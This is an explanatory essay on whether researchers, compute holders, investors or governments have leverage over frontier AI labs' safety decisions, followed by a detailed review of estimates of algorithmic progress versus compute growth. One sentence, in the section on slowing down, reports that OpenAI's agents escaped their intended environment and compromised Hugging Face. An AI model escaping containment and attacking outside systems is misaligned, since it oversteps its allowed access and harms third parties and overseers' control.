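# Ideas, Compute and Who Can Steer AI Safety

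## What AI labs depend on, and what counts as leverage over safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, make many of the decisions that affect it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every lab needs researchers who can find better methods. It also needs compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

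People who want to influence how labs handle safety often start from the labs' need for ideas and compute. They reason that if progress comes mainly from researchers' ideas, researchers may be able to set conditions, and if it comes mainly from compute, the owners of the chips or the investors who pay for them may be able to. This inference has several gaps, which are easier to see with some idea of what a lab does with its people and its chips.

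### How labs build a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building one into stages. Developers first collect raw text, filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

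Post-training makes the base model useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that this stage takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. They also find that a growing share of recent gains comes from post-training and from letting models use more compute on each answer. Finally, the lab adds tools and filters for harmful requests, then releases the product.

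This list leaves out experiments, the largest item in the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final runs, using the research spending they disclosed when they listed on the stock market. It calculates the cost of each released model's training run by dividing the number of operations by the speed the chips reach in practice, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. Final runs came to about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10 percent of $5 billion. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Three companies is a small sample and the error bars are wide, but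 the companies differ a lot in size and business model, and the pattern held for all of them.

A lab uses compute in two ways before it serves customers. Training compute goes into a particular model, and experiment compute goes into finding out which ideas work. The need for experiment compute makes the distinction between ideas and compute less clear, because a researcher with a promising method but no chips cannot learn whether it works on a large model.

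AI progress is usually broken down into three technical inputs, data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people behind each. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls these inputs the "AI triad". More compute lets a lab train a larger model on more data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times. Better algorithms let a lab get more out of the compute it has. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance, through better methods or data. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests. Estimates of the speed of this progress vary a good deal.

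Hardly anyone disputes that compute, data and ideas all matter to AI progress, but people disagree about how much each one counts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rests on the claim that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency together explain past gains and could keep growing at close to historical rates for about five more years. The Transformer, the network design behind most current models, is evidence for the importance of ideas, because its inventors used roughly the amounts of data and compute that others already had. A survey suggests that compute matters more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated how much progress the previous decade would have lost if each input had halved. They judged that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher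 effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. But the survey is weak evidence for either side, because the gaps between inputs were modest and so many people answered "none of it" or "all of it" that some had probably misread the question.

Spending is much less ambiguous. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A thousand researchers paid $5 million a year each, which is what star researchers earned in early 2025, would cost a tenth of OpenAI's compute commitments. But these figures don't show who has power over a lab. Just as an expensive machine can depend on a cheap part that only one company makes, a lab can depend heavily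 on an input it spends little on.

### The parties and the decisions

Five groups have some claim to influence over what labs do.

| Group | What it provides | How it could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Methods, experiments, the skill to run large training jobs | Refuse a project, quit, join a rival |
| Lab executives | Budgets, hiring, release dates | Decline to fund or ship something |
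| Investors | Capital for chips and salaries | Stay out of the next funding round |
| Compute holders | Chips and data-center capacity | Cut supply, or serve a rival first |
| Governments | Legal permission, export licences, contracts | Forbid an activity or attach conditions to it |

A compute holder is any party that owns or supplies AI chips, whether a chipmaker, a cloud company, or a lab with its own data centers. The groups overlap. Google trains frontier models, owns data centers and also rents capacity from SpaceX, whose customers also include Anthropic. Many researchers own shares in their employer. Executives are the people everyone else is trying to influence, but they also have leverage over staff and suppliers.

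"Safety" covers a great many choices, and four of them come up again and again in disputes between these groups.

*Compute for safety research.* Every chip a lab assigns to safety research comes from another use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a possible public disclosure with a hypothetical lab that spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable and 4 percent on research that does not. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where additional compute for safety research should come from. In Gan's economic model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying any capability too long. Taking compute from customers doesn't change the development timetable,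 while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays new capabilities and services. Which source is better depends on how much customers stand to gain once the frontier work is done. Under one set of assumptions, funding safety research early with compute taken from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is smaller. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The model is most useful for showing who is likely to object. Investors will notice the lost revenue if a lab cuts service to customers, while cutting capability research sets the lab back against its competitors and takes chips away from some of its own researchers.

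A lab decides whether independent evaluators can examine a model before release, how much access they get and how long they have. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Most such measures are still voluntary.

A lab decides when to release a model, which safeguards to include, and whether to publish the weights, which nobody can take back. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

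Larsen and Dean point out that any real slowdown must either cut an input, such as compute or human or automated labour, or impose a safeguard that makes the lab use its inputs less efficiently. A promise to be careful that does neither does not slow the lab. Whether to slow down has recently become a serious question inside the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

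### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that some group can steer these decisions, because labs depend on it, needs all of the following to be true:

1. Labs need some input that is scarce.
2. An identifiable group controls that input.
3. A lab cannot get the input, or a good enough substitute, from anyone else.
4. The group wants more safety than the lab would choose if left alone.
5. The group's members can act together, and the lab believes that they would.

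Each of these factual claims could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections test each one. People who argue about the balance of ideas and compute tend to focus on scarcity and take the rest for granted. But a group can control something scarce and still want what the lab wants, in which case it will use its bargaining power to get a better price.

There are two simple, competing views of who can steer AI safety. The first is that ideas matter most, so researchers have the power. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay written in early 2025 by a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments, argues for this view. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps a hundred people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, a number that had since grown. Training a replacement takes years, the essay argues, so losing staff can be fatal to a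 lab in a way it would not be to an ordinary software company. It also expects researchers to use this power for safety because they hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride invested in past decisions, and have less incentive to put the share price above everything else. Lab leaders have sometimes said similar things. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power."

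The other view is that compute determines which labs can compete, so the people who hold or fund it can steer safety. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports the first part of this view. It argues that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the gap through better ideas but probably cannot close it. Large labs can also afford more experiments and higher salaries, so many of the best ideas come from them anyway. If that is right, chips are the scarce resource, and the people to watch are those who make them, rent them out or pay for them. But the essay is about who can compete at the frontier, and it is a further inference that the same people can steer safety.

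Supplying the most important input to AI progress doesn't necessarily give someone control over labs, though both views assume it does. Good ideas may drive most of the progress, but researchers have little leverage over a lab if those ideas are published or rivals can work them out in a few months. Compute may matter more than anything else, but a particular cloud company has little leverage if three others would gladly sign the same contract. Chipmakers also have a financial reason not to push labs to slow down, since that would mean fewer orders from some of their best customers.

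The premise about substitutes is changing fastest, at least for researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on automating AI research, describes AI systems as already integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company's chief scientist called for a slowdown the same day. The ratio measures how much work the agents do, but it is harder to tell whether the lab could manage without the people who set that work and judge the results. Still, the trend worries people who think staff are the best check on the labs. An essay in the newsletter Obsolete tells lab employees that their pay and power both come from being irreplaceable in training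 the next model, and that their leverage will be the first to go if they automate their own work. Compute holders don't face this problem, because automated researchers need chips to run on, so automation raises the value of what compute holders sell. Economists try to measure how far chips can do the work of people with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another.

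### Leverage and outside options

Much of the writing on this subject confuses influence with leverage, which Belfield's paper usefully separates. As an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs, AI researchers can persuade because they know the subject, have access to decision-makers and can help set the terms of a debate early. As *workers who bargain*, they can penalise an employer that refuses them. Only this second kind of power is leverage as the term is used here, meaning the ability to change another party's decision by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. An executive who changes course after reading a memo has been persuaded, and may later be persuaded to change back.

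In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson wrote that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, so the claim that researchers are powerful is incomplete without saying over whom and compared with what alternative. Power is also a potential, visible only when A asks for something B does not want to give. The absence of conflict at a lab is therefore poor evidence of whether its staff have leverage. They may have none, or they may have plenty and have never asked for anything difficult.

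Economists call each side's alternative its *outside option*, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. The standard tool is the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. In it, the surplus is what the two sides can make together minus the total of what each could get alone. If the two have equal bargaining power, each gets its outside option plus half of the surplus.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion with a certain research team and $40 billion without it, and the team could earn $20 billion elsewhere. The surplus from working together is 100 − 40 − 20 = $40 billion, so an equal split gives the team $20 billion more than it could earn elsewhere. It can take that extra $20 billion as pay or as safety terms, such as a fixed share of compute for safety research. Now suppose the lab has other good people, or good agents, and would be worth $75 billion without the team. The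 surplus shrinks to $5 billion, and the team's share of it to $2.5 billion. The team's share falls because the lab has a better alternative, even though the team is as talented and the project is worth as much as before.

| Lab without the team | Team elsewhere | Surplus | Team's half | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 75 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

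In the bottom row, a better rival offer raises the team's total by 5, even though it leaves less surplus to share. If the lab without the team were worth more than 80, the surplus would be negative and the two would be better off separately.

The example also limits how much safety terms can cost the lab. If the team accepts 20 in pay, matching its outside offer, the lab can concede terms that cost it up to 40 before it would do better without the team. If the lab is worth 75 alone, the limit is 5. Holding back a flagship model for six months might easily cost more than that, while letting in an outside tester for two weeks might not. So a team can have leverage over small safety decisions and none over large ones. A team also has to care a good deal about safety to spend its surplus on these terms instead of a raise, since the benefits of a safer model go to everyone and a raise goes only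 to the people who bargained for it.

Wickelgren (2004) argues in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* that the Nash formula fits benefits a party enjoys during the talks, but often doesn't fit alternatives that end them. This complication applies directly to researchers with job offers. Someone selling a house, for example, can live in it while haggling, but accepting another buyer's offer ends the haggling with the first. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an alternative that ends the talks changes the bargain only if it beats what the party would have got without it. Experiments with students at the London School of Economics fitted this principle better than they fitted the Nash split.

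Resigning to join a rival ends the talks, which changes the calculation. Suppose neither side earns anything while they argue. They would then split the 100 evenly, because 50 is more than the lab's 40 or the team's 20 from walking away. Raising the team's rival offer from 20 to 30 would gain it nothing. But if the lab could be worth 75 alone, it would keep 75 and leave the team with 25. Actual disputes fall between this version and the earlier one, since staff who argue over a safety policy mostly keep their jobs and salaries while they argue. A job offer is worth different amounts in the two versions, but in both the team loses most of its bargaining power once the lab can do nearly as well without it.

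The threat to leave also has to be believable. A team that earns 40 where it is and could earn 20 elsewhere would lose half its income by walking out, and executives know this. Very high pay is a sign of leverage, but it also makes leaving over a matter of principle more expensive. The record of protests and departures is better evidence than this arithmetic of whether researchers follow through anyway.

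The same reasoning applies to a cloud company and a lab that rents from it. The lab's outside option is the next-best supplier of chips, and the cloud company's is the next-best customer. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that frontier labs probably use a minority of the world's AI compute. A cloud company that dropped a lab would therefore have other buyers for the capacity, so it would lose less by carrying out the threat. The lab might also try to rent some of the large amount of capacity that others hold.

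### One lab or the whole field, stopping or directing

When the team in the example leaves, its old lab falls from 100 to 40. The field as a whole may lose almost nothing, because the team now does much the same work at a rival, on the rival's chips. The easier it is for researchers to move, the more leverage they have over any single employer, but moving to a rival does little to slow all the labs down. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that labs struggle to keep top researchers even with enormous pay and vast computing resources, and describes the frontier as a single, tightly connected ecosystem.

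Leverage over the whole field requires a group that can withhold something from every lab at once, or get all the labs to hold back together. Emerson lists coalition as one way a weaker party can balance a relationship, because it denies the stronger party its alternatives. The public appeals of 2026 look like attempts to start such a coalition. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if that proved necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Two months later, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly urged a slowdown (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Neither appeal is leverage in the strict sense, since nobody threatened to withhold anything, but they show that many people inside the labs, including some at the top,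 did not think one company could solve the problem alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab had solved alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The power to stop something also differs from the power to direct it. In an appendix, Belfield borrows the political scientist George Tsebelis's idea of veto players, whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In 2020 the status quo was that AI researchers mostly did not build autonomous weapons. The US government and some managers wanted to change that, and a large group of employees could block them by refusing. With frontier AI, the status quo is that training continues, so executives, investors and, in practice, competitors can veto a slowdown. If researchers refuse to take part, training continues without them unless enough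 refuse at once.

Directing a lab's work takes more than the power to refuse, because it means shaping decisions from the inside, week after week, with knowledge of the details. The Brookings essay argues that a small number of committed employees can influence what a lab builds and how it tests it, but that probably no single employee could stop a release, since executives control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more per model. Compute holders are likely in the opposite position. A supplier can stop a lab almost completely by cutting off its chips, but to direct how the lab uses them, it would have to know what the lab is running on them. Larsen and Dean propose that labs log every workload, classify it as capability research or something else, and let an independent auditor check the result. They concede that capability research is hard to define crisply and that there are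 many edge cases. Until a system like this exists, a compute holder can ask a lab for more safety research but can't reliably check whether the lab has done any.

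## How fast algorithms improve

People who argue that ideas matter more than chips, or the reverse, usually compare two growth rates. Training compute is the easier one to count. Better methods have no unit of their own, so researchers express them as extra compute. If a new method lets a lab reach the old level of performance with half as many operations, the lab is as well off as if its training budget had doubled. Effective compute combines the two:

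effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those from two years earlier. The model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, the number the older methods would have needed to match its performance. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this efficiency factor. Cleaner training data and better network designs both raise it.

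### Two ways to estimate the factor

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, by then took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. This method is easy to follow, but the result depends on the chosen level. Epoch AI showed in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that this choice can change the estimate by about a factor of ten. Old algorithms can reach an easy level just by using more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. At a hard level, old algorithms might need almost unlimited compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

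The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of English text. They started from a known scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word (perplexity is the same measure on another scale). N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each weight and each piece of data counts for more every year, at a steady exponential rate, and estimated the rates that best fit the record. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates together give the growth in effective compute.

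"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency multiplied by about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI later recalculated the yearly interval on updated data and got 1.5 to 64.

The paper's best-known number is 22,000, the total efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 if the trend held throughout. It deserves less weight than the annual rate because, as Ho and colleagues point out, no gain of even 10,000 appears directly in their data, and because compounding magnifies any error in the rate. Over nine years, the slow end of the original interval gives a total gain of about 190 times, and the fast end gives about 17 million.

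A more basic objection is that the equation treats every lab in a given year as equally good. Some labs have better methods than others, and labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic's methods are so good that it leads with a modest dataset, while xAI makes up for weaker methods with more data. Small datasets would then do almost as well as large ones, so the fit would underestimate the effect of scale and attribute too much of the improvement over time to algorithms. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the error runs the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45 percent a year, but the fitted rate fell from 93 to 16.5 percent as the correlation between method quality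 and dataset size rose from −0.5 to 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the data and hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. The estimated growth rate of data efficiency has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small makes that rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The error applies to the exponential growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, progress of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 1.12 times, or 12 percent.

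### Newer estimates from capability scores

Predicting text is a narrow measure of what a model can do, and the 2024 estimate covers pre-training only. More recent work uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

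C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much a lab gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. This addresses part of Whitfill's objection, because the algorithm is fixed within such a family. Whatever compute does not explain goes into b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. With k at 0.168, that rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

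The estimate of k is the weak point, because only three model families had enough data. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The first two imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5 and 4 a year. Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20, because its slope is flatter and so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate is 9 when tracking the models with the most efficient recipes instead of the most capable models.

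*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure closer to practical work. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1 percent more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 percent. The rest of the calculation is roughly as follows. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. To produce that, effective compute had to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about 4-fold a year, which leaves roughly 3.5-fold for algorithms, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37. The estimate includes gains from post-training, but it too depends on two model families.

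Aaron Scher's much higher figure is for catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). A fast catch-up rate is therefore better evidence of how soon rivals can match a lab than of how quickly the lab itself can move ahead.

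Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, found the least training compute that reached each level of a widely used index of benchmark scores, and fitted a line for each level. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and about 60 on a weighted average. This is the fixed-level method again, but each line has only a handful of points, and a few give absurd rates, including one of 30,000 times a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, which implies an annual rate of 5^12, or 244 million times. Such cases affect the median less, so 16 is the better of Scher's two headline numbers. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

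### Post-training and benchmark scores

All of these estimates handle post-training badly because labs publish little about how much compute it takes. This is a serious gap, since so many recent gains come from post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated a 3x yearly gain from post-training alone, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

The best public evidence is about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to estimate how much compute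 a model like GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1. The gain was about 9 times on a test of PhD-level science questions. Gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value around 10, across three benchmarks and a similar comparison of two Claude models.

The extra training probably used less than 20 percent more compute, which makes this one of the largest single improvements on record. But it's a one-time jump, not an annual rate. It also shifts some of the compute from training to use. The Claude comparison suggests that about half the gain came from training and half from letting the model think longer, which made it produce 10 to 20 times as much text. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they looked at.

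Training aimed at benchmarks could also inflate the numbers. Labs know which tests their customers and rivals watch, and a model trained for a test will improve more on that test than on real work. Anson Ho guesses that this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent, though Ho could not say by how much.

A more recent approach, which came out of a dispute over how to pace AI development, measures how much models still improve when pre-training quality is held constant. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs set themselves limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how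 much that omission matters. Among open-weight models that predict text equally well after pre-training, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

If that holds elsewhere, a method that counts only text prediction, such as the one Ho and colleagues used in 2024, misses about half of recent progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading labs' closed models. Better algorithms account for only part of the missing half, because reinforcement learning and long answers also use a lot of compute.

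### Double counting and falling prices

Company insiders could in principle estimate the pace better than outsiders, since they know what their own training runs cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts this. Even if the pace was slower in the early years, it implies a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years, and Byrnes cannot find nearly that much. Byrnes counts less than a tenfold gain in the core learning algorithm since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer itself and a correction to how labs balance model size against data. That total includes perhaps 2 or 3 times from designs that use only part of the network for each word, less than 1.5 times from five smaller changes together, and another factor of 2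 that Byrnes allows for everything else.

Byrnes suspects that some of the rest is double counting. Suppose a lab's chips perform 60 percent of the operations they are capable of. The lab buys twice as many chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and they drop to 40 percent. Engineers then find ways to get back to 60. The lab may record this as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times. But it now performs twice as many operations as before, and the count of training compute already includes that doubling. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 gives a total gain of 3 times, when the true gain is 2. New chips that handle less precise arithmetic can cause the same double counting.

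Estimates based on the number of operations used in a training run avoid this error. Byrnes rejects Epoch AI's 2024 figure for another reason, that much of it reflects a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models, and the argument about Amodei is partly a guess at what Amodei was counting.

A small case gives some support to the lower numbers. Nanochat, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of roughly 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering for the particular chips and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is about a factor of 100, or 1.9 times a year. The learning algorithms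 alone account for about 1.26 times a year. The breakdown is a guess and the model is tiny, but the case shows that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on whether better data counts as an algorithm.

People also cite the falling price of using models as a measure of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware, and some from competition, which pushes sellers to cut their margins. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which have little markup because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year.

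This matches the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues almost exactly, but only by coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured the computation needed to answer a question, while Ho and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train a model. The two can move in different directions. A lab can spend more than ever on a huge model and then distil it into a small one that is cheap to run, and Byrnes thinks this explains most of the fall in prices. Reasoning models do the opposite, saving money on training but making each answer more expensive. Cheaper answers are therefore poor evidence that a newcomer could train a competitive model with fewer chips.

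### Compute against algorithms

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, reviewed most of this evidence, including the objections to Ho's own papers. Ho called Whitfill's argument about bias "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy". But several methods with different flaws all gave estimates of severalfold gains a year. One of OpenAI's 2025 open models also easily beat GPT-3 with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

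| Estimate | Evidence | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Catch-up on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgment from all of the above, February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

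The ranges in the last two rows are 80 percent intervals around personal forecasts. The others come from the spread in the data.

Epoch AI had not published a newer overall figure by November 2026. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as in the two years before. This is consistent with faster algorithmic progress, but it doesn't separate better methods from the extra compute that labs put into reinforcement learning.

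According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so we can calculate each factor's share of the growth. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 3 is 1.10, so compute supplies 1.61 out of 2.71, or 59 percent. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, their logarithm is 2.30 and compute's share drops to 41 percent.

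| Algorithms improve, per year | Effective compute grows, per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 5 times | 25 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

Compute and algorithms contribute equally if algorithms also improve fivefold a year, and every range in the earlier table includes that rate. The data are therefore not enough to tell which has contributed more. The uncertainty about compute growth hardly matters by comparison, since assuming fourfold or sixfold growth instead of fivefold changes compute's share by about three or four percentage points.

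In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that compute had contributed more than algorithms to progress in language models. They compared a millionfold growth in training compute from 2014 to 2023 with the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, which attributes about 58 percent of the combined gain to compute. A separate calculation, which averages how much each factor improved text prediction, attributed 60 to 95 percent to compute. Anson Ho's 2026 guess puts algorithms ahead of compute, mostly because it includes post-training.

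The compute figure also has problems, because it tracks the largest training runs, and those do not always produce the best models. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that most Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training. A model that beats Grok 4 with a fifth of its compute owes its whole lead to better methods and data, perhaps including data generated by larger models.

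The fivefold trend may also be hard to sustain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, labs would need to add chips faster to keep up the pace, which would make them more dependent on chip suppliers.

None of these shares measures what researchers contribute. The part credited to algorithms includes training data that labs buy from outside contractors, which Anson Ho estimates costs OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars. The decomposition also leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments to find better methods. So even at 10 times a year, the 59 percent credited to algorithms depends partly on chips.

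## Why many better algorithms pay off only with more compute

Algorithmic progress depends on chips for experiments and for large training runs. Many of the best methods save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one, so a lab has to train at scale to get their full benefit.

Most estimates treat a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of scale, f(C). A model trained with the old method and C operations performs as well as one trained with the new method and C / f(C) operations. If f(C) is 4 at every scale, the new method cuts the compute needed for any training run by three quarters. If f(C) rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement. The table compares two hypothetical methods, one of each kind.

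| Compute the old method uses | Gain from method X (constant) | Gain from method Y (scale-dependent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 operations | 4 | 2 |
| 10^21 operations | 4 | 8 |
| 10^24 operations | 4 | 32 |

Researchers who could only afford runs of 10^18 operations would prefer X, and would be wrong about which method a frontier lab should use.

### Taking the Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a model at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

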